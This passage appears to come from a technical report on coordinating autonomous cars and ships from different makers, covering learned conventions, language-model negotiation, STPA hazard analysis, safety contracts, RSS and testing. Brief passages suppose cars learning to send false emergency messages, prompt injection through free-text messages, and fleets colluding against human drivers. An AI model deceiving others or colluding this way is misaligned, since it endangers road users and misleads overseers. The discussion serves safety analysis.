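At a crossing, for example, suppose that a rule based on position settles every encounter, while a rule based on arrival order fails in the 10% that are nearly ties. Self-play may produce the position rule, which scores 1. However, "the car on the right goes" and "the car on the left goes" work equally well, and separate training runs may produce different ones. In other-play, one of the cars sees a mirrored road half the time. The position rule then scores only 0.5 on average, so training favours arrival order, which still scores 0.9.

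Other-play needs a list of the problem's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns approximate symmetries instead, but demonstrates this in a card game, which has far fewer possible situations than a street. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) identifies another limit, which is that sometimes nothing sets one option apart, as if all ten levers were worth 1 point. It instead has each player read which part of the scene the other is attending to. Cars of different makes would probably need a new type of message to do this.

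Hu and colleagues also assume that the designers cannot agree on a convention beforehand. Car makers can agree on one, and traffic law already sets many, such as which side of the road to drive on. Other-play is therefore most useful where the law sets no convention.

### Negotiating in ordinary language

Language models can fail to coordinate with each other even though their training text includes a great deal about how people drive. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which two players must cross a single-file bridge without communicating. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each produced a strategy for who should do what, but the two strategies were incompatible. DeepSeek V3.2 produced a more complicated strategy that did poorly even when paired with a copy of itself. The game is a toy problem, but it resembles a narrow street between parked cars.

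In the Talking Vehicles project, Jiaxun Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated situations in which cars controlled by language models had to exchange messages in English to avoid a collision or keep traffic moving. After each attempt, the models discussed what had gone wrong and how to do better. Their messages became more useful than those of similar models that hadn't practised this way. But cars that practise together may develop conventions that other cars don't understand, so a fair test would pair cars that had practised in separate groups.

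*LangCoop* (Xiangbo Gao and colleagues, 2025) has cars send each other short texts instead of camera images. In simulation, this cut data by 96%, to under 2 kilobytes per message, while driving performance remained competitive. Such a text is still about five times the size of a typical status message, so a car sending two texts a second would use as much of the radio channel as one sending ten status messages a second.

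In *V2V-LLM* (Hsu-kuang Chiu and colleagues, 2025), several cars send processed sensor data to one language model, which suggests a path and answers questions such as whether something is hidden behind a large vehicle. This is cooperative perception with an added language model, rather than negotiation between cars. The tests used recordings of real drives, so the other vehicles could not respond to the suggested path. The three projects use different tasks and measures, so their results do not show which approach is safest.

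Delay limits where language can help. If a model needs one second to produce each message, a proposal and a reply take two seconds. A car at 14 metres per second covers 28 metres in that time, more than the 21 metres it needs for an emergency stop. Language is therefore better suited to vehicles that have already stopped. The Cybercab stuck between two Waymos in Austin could have asked the car behind to reverse first, a request that a fixed message format might not include.

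Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. "I'll go after the white van" is unclear if there are two white vans, and the receiving car may identify the wrong one. It can request clarification, but this takes another second or two. A fixed format avoids the ambiguity by giving the object's position and the time of the manoeuvre.

False messages are harder to deal with. A car could send a message that its passenger has a medical emergency, which the receiving car's sensors could not check. If such messages help a car go first, a system that learns from its score may start sending false ones without anyone intending it to. Free text also creates a new risk, prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions that can change how the receiving model behaves.

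A sensible compromise would be to let cars discuss a problem in language but commit to a solution only in a fixed format. The receiving car would then apply its ordinary safety checks to the agreed path, regardless of what the cars had discussed. A misunderstanding could still waste time but would be much less likely to cause a collision.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems have compatible goals but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others.

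Two cars miscoordinate if, for example, they follow different right-of-way rules at a crossing. Videos show deployed robotaxis blocking each other, but no public evidence shows that incompatible learned conventions caused any of these standoffs. Researchers have demonstrated such incompatibility only in simulations and simple games.

One example of conflict in traffic is a car that learns others will brake for it and so forces its way into gaps. Its passengers arrive sooner, but everyone else is worse off. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility but does not test it. It is unknown whether deployed robotaxis do this to each other.

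Sisask and colleagues simulated cars with different goals by giving each one a random weight between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions. If the weights are spread evenly, about 19% of pairs include a car with a weight below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver can only partly compensate for a careless one. Part of the excess may have occurred because cars with low weights stayed in the simulation after a collision and could collide again.

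Collusion in traffic remains conjecture. For example, the pricing software of two robotaxi companies might learn to keep fares high without any agreement between the companies. Li and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example from electricity markets. On the road, cars from two fleets might learn to let each other through quickly while human drivers wait. Tests that measured only the automated cars' delays would show this as an improvement.

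### Evolving norms and fixed protocols

Li and colleagues argue that engineers cannot anticipate every interaction between independently built systems. They want AI systems in transport, energy and other infrastructure to develop their own norms, form coalitions and adjust their goals after deployment. In their framework, a norm can take the form of a penalty:

adjusted goal = original goal − α × H.

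Here H measures an undesirable behaviour, such as forcing other cars to brake, and α sets how heavily it counts. The cars would revise such norms as they observed the effects of their actions and learned what others expected of them.

The strongest part of this argument is that fixed rules leave gaps. No rulebook covers every combination of parked vans, closed lanes and confused drivers, and standards take years to agree. But the paper is a position paper without experiments. It describes the change in a norm P over time with the equation

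dP/dt = −γ(P − P*),

where P* is the norm at which the group settles and γ is the speed of adjustment. If γ is positive and P* is fixed, P always approaches P*. The equation therefore assumes that the cars will reach a stable norm, which is the very thing that needs to be shown. The paper itself acknowledges that norms may never settle, that continual updates may lead to oscillating decisions, and that it would be unclear who is responsible for harm.

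Experiments with adaptive cars do not yet fill this gap. *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Lu, Tian and Lin, 2025) reports that simulated cars that adjusted their strategies from past interactions collided less often than cars using two standard methods from game theory. But the part of the cars' score meant to encourage cooperation is a penalty drawn at random from the range of past collision counts, so a car can learn little from it about which of its own actions were cooperative.

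Cars that learn on the road also make mistakes there. In Li and colleagues' example, cars test how closely they can follow each other, and "a minor fender bender might teach a valuable lesson". Such experiments belong in a simulator, because other road users have not agreed to take part. A norm that keeps changing also undermines earlier safety tests, because those tests covered cars that behaved differently.

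A newcomer can follow a fixed protocol from its first day, and an investigator can tell who broke it. But having a protocol does not ensure that vehicles follow it. The cars in Tartu's simulated traffic ignored give-way lines because nothing in their training rewarded them for giving way there. A maker that uses self-play therefore has to build the protocol into the training score or enforce it with separate software.

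Whether cars can change their behaviour gradually or must all change together can depend on what happens while only some have changed. A car that learns to leave a slightly longer gap remains compatible with other cars, so makers can let such habits evolve within safe limits. Changing the rules about who goes first or which side to drive on is dangerous if only half the cars change. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the whole country changed over at the same hour. Changes to right-of-way rules and to the meaning of messages between cars need the same coordination.

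## Hazard analysis for systems that interact

A shared protocol determines which vehicle or vessel goes first only in the situations its designers considered. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for the remaining dangers before they cause an accident. They traditionally divide a system into parts, study how each part could fail, and combine the results. As Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), this method works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways that engineers can study one pair at a time.

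Vehicles and vessels that interact can break all of these conditions. In the San Francisco blackout, each robotaxi's wait depended on how many others were requesting help. Honking by Waymo's cars was useful when directed at human drivers on streets, but served no purpose when the cars honked at each other in a parking lot. Cars on a ring road form a feedback loop. A ship that meets two others may be able to fulfil its duty to either one but not both.

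Leveson and Thomas give an example in which every part worked. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the ship's motion triggered the devices. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analysis of the car alone would have missed this problem, because it arose from the interaction between the device and the ferry.

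### What the car standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, for example because a brake controller's memory is corrupt. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

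ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions but a system's specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but does not recognise a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while relying on an assistance system.

A company applying either standard treats another maker's car as part of the surroundings. Suppose two cars exchange a valid message during a merge and nothing malfunctions, but their makers have interpreted one field differently. Under ISO 21448, each maker could treat the misunderstanding as a gap in its own specification. However, it cannot find the gap by studying that specification alone, and it has no authority to change the other car.

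*Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) makes the same criticism of ISO 26262, that it was not designed for several vehicles. The paper used the 2011 edition. The 2018 edition extended the standard to lorries and buses but kept its focus on malfunctions.

### A motorway merge in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats safety as a control problem. An analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for reasons a controller might give them. A component failure is only one possible reason. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) notes that older methods, such as fault tree analysis, concentrate on failures.

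In another version of the motorway merge example, the two cars come from different makers. Both start 100 metres from the merge point at 25 metres per second. The slip-road car sends a request to go first, and the motorway car accepts. The slip-road car will reach the merge point after four seconds. The motorway car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it will arrive after five seconds, travelling at 15 metres per second.

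**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The losses to prevent are injury or death, damage to vehicles, and a blocked road. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: the two merging cars are too close to avoid a collision.
- H2: a vehicle behind them has too little room to slow down.
- H3: a car is standing at the end of the slip road or in a motorway lane.

These hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, which here includes both cars and the traffic behind them. Oscarsson and colleagues analysed a cooperative driving module for a 2016 competition between university teams. They drew the boundary around the module, so the other vehicles it communicated with by radio were outside the system. All seven hazards they identified concerned their own car getting too close to something, or accelerating or braking too hard. Even STPA can therefore leave out the traffic further back if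 the analyst starts from a single vehicle.

**Step 2: the control structure.** Each car has an automated driving system that controls its engine, brakes and steering and receives feedback from its sensors. Neither system controls the other, but they are linked by the request, the acceptance, any cancellation and the trajectories that both cars broadcast. The two makers are at the level above, where they supply software and receive reports from the road. The cars behind have their own control loops and are linked to the merge only by what their drivers or sensors can detect.

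Each driving system also has a process model, which is STPA's term for a controller's internal picture of what it is trying to control. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which applies the method to electric air taxis, explains that a controller uses this model to make decisions. For the merge, the model has to include where the other car is, what that car has agreed to and what it will do next, but sensors can measure only the car's position.

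**Step 3** identifies unsafe control actions. A command is unsafe only in particular contexts, because designers would leave out any command that was always dangerous. The table gives examples of all four types for the two main actions.

| Type | Motorway car makes room | Slip-road car enters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It accepts the request but does not slow down (H1) | It stays on the slip road after the motorway car has made room, and the slip road runs out (H3) |
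| Wrong | It slows down with a lorry close behind (H2) | It enters although the motorway car has refused (H1) |
| Mistimed | It starts to slow so late that it has to brake hard (H2) | It enters after the motorway car has begun to speed up again (H1) |
| Wrong duration | It speeds up before the other car is fully in the lane (H1) | It takes so long to change lanes that it blocks both (H3) |

Analysts then turn each entry into a requirement. For example, the motorway car must not speed up until the other car is fully in the lane or has cancelled. A real analysis produces many more entries. Oscarsson and colleagues found 98 unsafe control actions in nine control loops. One such action was the software switching on cooperative cruise control without specifying which car to follow. They rated almost all the resulting requirements at level D, partly because their experimental car had no airbags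 and no backup system.

In step 4, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. For the cruise control example, Oscarsson and colleagues identified a scenario in which the radio link and the car's own perception fail at the same time, but the next two scenarios involve no failures.

Suppose the protocol does not specify whether an acceptance fixes the order of the cars or a time slot. The slip-road car's maker has interpreted it as fixing the order, so the motorway car must stay behind however long the merge takes. The motorway car's maker has interpreted it as a time slot, which lapses if the slip-road car is late. A van ahead then slows the slip-road car, which will now arrive in five seconds instead of four, at the same time as the motorway car. Both cars broadcast correct trajectories, and both programs detect the conflict. But the slip-road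 car's program predicts that the motorway car will slow further because it has given up priority, while the motorway car's program predicts that the slip-road car will wait because its slot has lapsed. Both cars keep going until emergency braking is the only option left. The two process models contain the same positions and speeds and differ only in which car has to yield.

The other scenario can happen even when the merge goes perfectly. To make room, the motorway car slows by 10 metres per second. In the road test by Gunter and colleagues, a drop in speed grew by about 23% from each car to the next. If the cars behind the motorway car respond the same way, the fourth of them slows by about 23 metres per second and the fifth has to stop. A drop this large might grow at a different rate, but any growth makes the merge more dangerous for people who took no part in it. If the two cars had agreed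 400 metres before the merge point instead of 100, the motorway car would have slowed by only 3 metres per second, and the fifth car behind it by about 8.

Each scenario leads to a requirement that neither maker would have found by looking for faults. The protocol must define what the cars have agreed to once one accepts the other's request, and a car must refuse a late request if making room would mean braking hard with traffic close behind.

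### Combinations of actions

The table lists one car's action at a time, but whether an action is safe often depends on what the other car is doing. If each car can either go first or give way, two of the four combinations are dangerous, because both cars go or both give way. An analyst using ordinary STPA can describe these cases by putting the other car's action in the context column, but has to think of each case.

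Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, propose systematically listing the combinations of controllers' actions. Two controllers that can each take two actions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of actions taken and not taken. Eight more cases cover timing, where one controller starts or ends its action before the other starts or ends its own. The analyst then describes the circumstances, if any, in which each combination is dangerous.

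The number of possible combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If ten cars have two actions each, and each action can be taken or not, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. In his doctoral thesis at MIT, Kopeikin (2024) describes an algorithm that keeps the number manageable by working with more abstract combinations first. If ten cars need the same space, an analyst could begin with three cases: none goes, exactly one goes, or several go.

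Analysts using the method, which Kopeikin calls STPA-Teaming, then look for causes in nine features of teamwork. One is cognitive alignment, a match between the controllers' process models, which was missing in the scenario about order and time. Others include sharing or handing over authority for an action, and changes in who belongs to the group or who can communicate with whom. The framework also distinguishes systems designed together from those that "meet in field", like the two merging cars.

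Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in this way and found more complex teamwork in systems not yet in service than in those already in use. They caution that the sample is not representative. One of their examples is ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS. Their control structure for it includes both crews and the air traffic controllers as well as the two aircraft's computers. An analysis of TCAS with this structure would have included the combination that occurred over Überlingen, where the computer and the controller gave one crew opposite instructions.

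The evidence that the extension finds more than ordinary STPA is promising but limited. Kopeikin applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying as a team, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. But this is a single case study by the person who developed the method, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something new. The evidence would be more convincing if separate teams analysed the same system, some with ordinary STPA and some with the extension.

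Other work supports the concern behind the method. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) examined three driver assistance systems for use together in a car and found conflicts that would have prevented them from working on the road. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* reports that observers of Norwegian missions with several drones recorded poor communication, unclear roles, and mismatched intentions between operators and drones. Two rival car makers can expect such problems too if a single organisation has them with its own drones.

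### Whether STPA can be complete

Critics object that an analyst can never know whether STPA has found everything. Oscarsson and colleagues, who liked the method overall, found that the search for causes amounted to brainstorming, which stopped when nobody had more ideas. The result therefore depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, as it does with older methods.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives scenarios a fixed structure so that reviewers can check which kinds are missing. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* adds that such a structure could allow mathematical proof that the scenarios cover every case. This would be an improvement, but the proof would apply only to the control structure the analyst has drawn. For example, if the diagram of a merge leaves out the cars behind, a complete set of scenarios will leave them out too.

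Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. Their best evidence comes from accidents that had already happened but were unknown to the analysts. In some of these cases, only the analysts using STPA found the cause. That is a good reason to use the method, but its list of hazards may still be incomplete, so a maker also needs a way to keep its cars safe in situations that are not on the list.

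### A safety contract for the merge

A safety contract states what one system guarantees to others if the contract's stated assumptions hold. Software engineers have long used such contracts between parts of a program. Contracts appeal to two makers whose systems interact because each can prove its own guarantee without access to the other's software.

For the merge, the cars could have these contracts, with times counted from the acceptance:

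| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Slip-road car | The motorway car will not arrive before 4.8 seconds | It will enter by 4.2 seconds, or cancel |
| Motorway car | The slip-road car will enter by 4.5 seconds, or cancel | It will not arrive before 5.0 seconds |

The contracts fit together if each guarantee is at least as strict as the other car's assumption. These contracts fit even if the two clocks differ by a tenth of a second. If a car could guarantee entry only by 4.6 seconds, its contract would not fit, and the motorway car should refuse its request. The contracts also resolve the confusion about order and time, because they state a time.

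While the agreement lasts, both cars keep checking their assumptions. With every new trajectory, the motorway car recalculates when the slip-road car will enter and compares its reported position with its own radar measurement. If the van slows the slip-road car and delays its expected entry to five seconds, the check fails immediately, before any dangerous situation develops.

The cars then need a fallback, which is harder to design than the guarantees. The obvious choice is for the slip-road car to abandon the merge and stop. Stopping before the merge point takes braking of just over 4 metres per second squared if the car starts one second after the acceptance, and more than 6, which is emergency braking, if it starts after two seconds. If the makers allow at most 5 metres per second squared for a fallback, the car must start braking within 1.5 seconds of the acceptance, even without any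 allowance for reaction time.

After that, the motorway car has to make more room. Because it has already been slowing down, it can still stop within the same limit until about 2.8 seconds. From then until the slip-road car enters at four seconds, neither car can stop within that limit, so they depend on harder braking. An earlier agreement would give them more time for a fallback and disrupt the traffic behind less.

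Both cars must also switch responsibility at the same moment. If the slip-road car's deadline for giving up were 1.5 seconds and the motorway car's were 2, then for half a second neither car would be responsible. Fallbacks can also create new hazards. For example, a shared rule that makes many cars stop at once could block a whole road.

### Conditional safety certificates

The contracts in the merge have fixed terms. In *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013), Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation describe a more flexible version, called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Before a product goes on sale, its developers prepare a certificate containing several possible guarantees, each with conditions that other systems or the surroundings must meet. When two systems connect, their software compares the certificates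 and works out which guarantees apply. In one of the paper's examples, a tractor may take speed commands from a baler built by another manufacturer.

A car's certificate might allow it to merge with a one-second gap if the other car guarantees its reported position to within 1 metre, and with a two-second gap if the guarantee is to within 3 metres. If the other car offers no guarantee, the car would merge using its own sensors and give way to everyone. If satellite reception got worse under a bridge, the cars would automatically switch to the longer gap and keep cooperating.

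ConSerts require the other system to have a valid certificate and both makers to define their terms in the same way. "Position to within 1 metre" could mean 95% or 99.999% of the time, and a safety argument built on one meaning may fail under the other. The certificates provide no guarantees about pedestrians, older cars or anything else without a certificate.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

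A car therefore also needs a safety rule for road users who have promised nothing. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car ahead as

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂,

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The formula covers the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b₁ or harder.

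Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response time is half a second, a is 2, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then 58 metres, a time headway of 2.3 seconds. If b₁ is also 8, the distance falls to 16 metres. The braking assumptions therefore matter more than anything else in the formula, and Mobileye's paper leaves the values for regulators to set.

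Messages can justify a shorter following distance. If the front car guarantees that it will not brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls from 58 to 45 metres. But the front car might then have to break its guarantee to avoid a child on the road, so it should give this guarantee only when it has a clear view ahead.

RSS can also show whether the terms of a contract are safe. If the slip-road car enters at four seconds, the motorway car is 16 metres from the merge point and travelling at 17 metres per second. If the slip-road car is 5 metres long, the gap is 11 metres, and the formula requires 10.2. If it enters at 4.2 seconds, as both contracts allow, the gap is 7.6 metres and the formula requires 8.2. The two contracts match, but they permit a merge that is too close under these settings. The makers should therefore derive the times in their contracts from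 a distance rule, not just check that the two sides match.

RSS has further rules for cutting in, right of way and places with a limited view. A car that has the right of way must still avoid a collision with a car that fails to yield, if it can do so without causing another accident. RSS needs no messages and makes weaker assumptions about others than ConSerts do, but it still assumes that the front car will not brake harder than b₂ and that a car behind will respond within the set time. If every road user follows the rules and measures distances correctly, there will be no collisions. If someone else does not, a car that follows RSS may still be hit, though it will not be to blame under the model.

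RSS also does not ensure that cars make progress, since two cars that wait for each other are safe. Cars need both RSS, or something like it, to set a minimum distance from others, and an agreement about which goes first.

### Interactions that nobody foresaw

To some extent, contracts and certificates cover only the interactions that their designers foresaw, but designers do not have to foresee every cause. The motorway car checks whether the slip-road car will arrive in time, and this check works in the same way whether the delay comes from a van, a puncture or a learned habit of hesitating.

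The check cannot detect harm that nobody chose to measure. If the contract has no term for the traffic behind, both cars can meet every term of it while the fifth car back comes to a stop. The same problem could have arisen with Waymo's honking, because a contract for the warning would probably have covered the distance between two cars but not how many people the noise woke.

Contracts therefore depend on the quality of the hazard analysis behind them, and makers need to update both after the cars are on the road. Logs of broken assumptions would help. If the share of merges that exceed their time limit rises from one in 10,000 in the first month to one in 1,000 in the sixth, something in the traffic or the software has changed, and engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt. To find hazards the contracts don't cover, makers also need reports from people outside the agreement, such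 as bus companies and fire departments.

### A safety case for a connection

A safety case brings this work together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE, 2022) sets out how to build one. The developer first defines where the system will operate and identifies hazardous scenarios there. The developer then defines a safe way of operating, derives requirements, and argues that the design meets them. Separate stages cover failures, verification, and what the system does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

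SACE would cover the slip-road car well, including what it should do if the motorway car behaves unexpectedly. But SACE addresses one autonomous system and its surroundings, so a safety case for each car would not automatically show that the merge is safe.

Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, argues for a case that covers everything an autonomous ship depends on, ashore as well as on board. One of his examples is a fire in the control centre on land, which could affect a ship whose own equipment is working. He also wants hazard identification to continue throughout the system's life, because new dependencies appear after the design is finished.

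Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, concentrate on the evidence for the AI components. They recommend combining IEC 61508, the usual standard for safety electronics, with IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sorts AI by how far existing standards can cover it. IEC 61508 was written mainly for systems that respond predictably. Rule-based software that does not learn in operation can follow the existing standards, while a learned perception system needs additional methods. On this basis, it would be easier to argue that a merge is safe if it uses fixed messages and written rules than if it uses a learned negotiating policy.

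A case for the connection between two makers' cars would have to support several claims that a case for one car can leave out:

- Both makers give every message the same meaning, including when an agreement ends.
- Each car stays safe if a message is late, lost or false, or if the other car breaks its guarantee.
- Every combination of the two cars' actions is either safe or leads to a fallback that both cars apply in the same way.
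- The merge does not endanger the traffic behind, even if hundreds of cars on the same road use the same rule.
- A software update by either maker does not invalidate any of this.

The claim about updates may be the hardest to maintain. If the motorway car's maker raises the car's normal braking from 2 to 3 metres per second squared, that car may remain safe, but the slip-road car's calculations and the effect on following traffic change. Each maker would therefore have to check every update against the contract and notify the others if a term no longer holds.

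It is also unclear who would write such a case, since neither maker has the other's evidence. A common contract solves part of this problem. Ten makers form 45 pairs, but if they all adopt the same contract, one proof from each is enough to cover every pair. The makers cannot divide up effects on other traffic in this way, because no maker's proof covers the fifth car behind a merge. A road authority or standards body would have to take responsibility for that part of the argument, and would need data from all ten makers.

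## Testing vehicles and vessels from different makers together

A safety case for merges between cars from two makers needs evidence from tests that run both makers' programs together. These tests are hard to plan because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of programs.

### How many encounters a test needs

If ten software versions are in use, they form 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 pairings, counting those in which a version meets a copy of itself. Groups of three also need testing, because rules that work for two ships can fail when three are on crossing courses. The ten versions form 10 × 11 × 12 / 6 = 220 groups of three.

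Suppose testers want to show that a pairing fails in fewer than one encounter in a million. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n encounters without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To reach a bound of one in a million, they need about three million encounters without a failure for one pairing, 165 million for all 55 pairings, and 660 million for the groups of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers then need about 4.7 million encounters in total for that pairing.

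Encounters accumulate slowly on public roads. If cars from two fleets meet 1,000 times a day in places where one has to give way, it would take more than eight years to record three million encounters. Those encounters would not be fully independent either, because meetings in the same narrow street on dry days repeat nearly the same test.

Road testing is impractical even for one maker. Moylan's *Testing for emergent behaviours in complex systems* cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that automated cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers, with the death rate measured to within 20%. If nobody died during the test, the 3/n rule would require about 275 million miles, since American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is still far too many to repeat for every pairing of makers.

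When one of the ten makers releases a new version, the old evidence no longer fully covers 10 of the 55 pairings and 55 of the 220 groups of three. Repeating the 10 pair tests would take 30 million encounters. If all ten makers released a version every month, testers would have to repeat 100 pair tests a month. While a maker is still installing an update, its old version stays in use, so there are eleven versions and 66 pairings.

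Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that an update does not affect how the car deals with others. This is easier for written rules than for a learned policy, because retraining can change behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect.

### Coupled simulators

A simulator can run millions of encounters, but it has to represent the traffic, each car's sensors and controls, and the radio channel. Engineers usually connect specialised simulators to do this. *The OpenCDA Open-source Ecosystem for Cooperative Driving Automation Research* (2023) describes combining a driving simulator with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. In one motorway test, SUMO controlled the simulated human-driven cars, while the researchers' software drove a platoon of four cars and a fifth car on the ramp. The fifth car had to agree with the platoon on a position and join it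 before the ramp lane ended. Because one team's software drove all five cars, the test could not reveal misunderstandings between different makers' software. Testers could look for these by running another company's software in the fifth car.

Veins, another open-source package, couples SUMO with a radio network simulator, so lost messages change how the simulated cars move, and dense traffic causes more losses. A radio model with a fixed loss rate would leave out this feedback.

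Coupled simulators run separately and exchange data only at set moments. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, express the exchange as

u(tᵢ) = L y(tᵢ),

where y contains the outputs of all the simulators at moment tᵢ, u contains their inputs, and the matrix L specifies which output goes to which input. Between two exchanges, each simulator works with old data.

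This delay can produce waves that would not occur on a road. Suppose a driving simulator calculates the gap to the car ahead and passes it to the simple cruise controller 0.1 seconds late. By the earlier condition, this raises the smallest stable headway from 1.53 to 1.63 seconds. A line of cars with a headway of 1.6 seconds would amplify disturbances in the simulation but damp them on the road. Testers should therefore repeat any surprising result with a shorter interval between exchanges.

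Simulations can also use makers' real software. Moylan, whose company sells driving simulators, describes OmniCAV, a British project that built a digital copy of a 32-kilometre road loop in Oxfordshire. A maker supplies data about its vehicle and as much of its software and hardware as possible, and the simulator adds weather and other road users. This removes one source of error, but the result still depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave. Engineers can investigate a specific failure that occurs in simulation, but even a million successful runs may only mean that the model leaves out whatever would cause a failure.

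### Searching for rare failures

Most simulated encounters are uneventful, so testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous ones. Suppose two makers' cars can fail only when a message is lost during a merge on a wet road, and that these conditions occur in one encounter in 10,000. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million, testers must show that the cars fail in fewer than one in 100 of these encounters. By the 3/n rule, this takes 300 runs without a failure instead of three million. The saving depends on knowing how often such encounters occur and on being right that the others are safe.

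Adaptive stress testing is an automated search for dangerous cases. Sitorus and colleagues have a learning program control several simulated ships, and reward it for making them collide with a ship that runs collision-avoidance software. They penalize abrupt course changes to keep the encounters plausible. Because the program cannot observe the internal state of the tested software, it uses a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. The trained program also worked in different encounters, and the researchers could make it effective against another version of the collision-avoidance software. If this holds more widely, testers would not have to restart their search after every update.

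The study tested one ship's software against ships steered to hit it. When two makers' programs each steer to avoid the other's ship, they may fail in other ways, such as both turning the same way. To find such failures, testers could let each program control its own ship while the search program chooses the starting positions, wind, sensor errors and lost messages.

Another approach scores every run and uses the scores to choose the next one. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, write requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. If the requirement is to stay at least 0.5 nautical miles from another ship throughout an encounter, a closest pass of 0.62 scores 0.12, and a pass of 0.45 scores −0.05, a violation. A statistical model called a Gaussian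 process then estimates the scores of untested encounters from those of similar tested ones, with an uncertainty for each estimate. The next simulation tests a case where the estimate is low or very uncertain. The search ends when it finds a violation or has covered the chosen range of cases with enough confidence.

The researchers tried this on a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. The method can show much more than random testing because it also predicts scores for encounters that nobody ran. But it assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, which can be false when ships interact. In the earlier overtaking example, both ships stand on only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of 22.5 degrees, which happens in a narrow band of angles. If scores are good on both sides of that band, the model could wrongly predict a good score inside it.

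The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of ships. Describing another ship's starting position, course and speed takes four numbers. If each number can take ten values, there are 10,000 cases with one other ship and 100 million with two.

### Formal verification

A model checker checks a property against every state that a modelled system can reach, instead of a sample of runs. If it finds no violation, the property holds for the whole model. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to the decisions that vehicles make when they join or leave a platoon.

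To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader signals the vehicle behind the chosen position to open its gap to about 17 metres, and then accepts the request. The joining vehicle's driver changes lanes by hand. The software switches on automatic speed control to approach the vehicle ahead, and switches on automatic steering once the distance is less than 20 metres. After the vehicle reports that it has joined, the one behind closes its gap to about 5 metres.

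The researchers proved, among other properties, that a vehicle starts the lane change only if its program has recorded the leader's agreement, and switches on automatic steering only if the program has recorded that the vehicle is close enough. They also proved that a vehicle that receives an agreement eventually starts the lane change.

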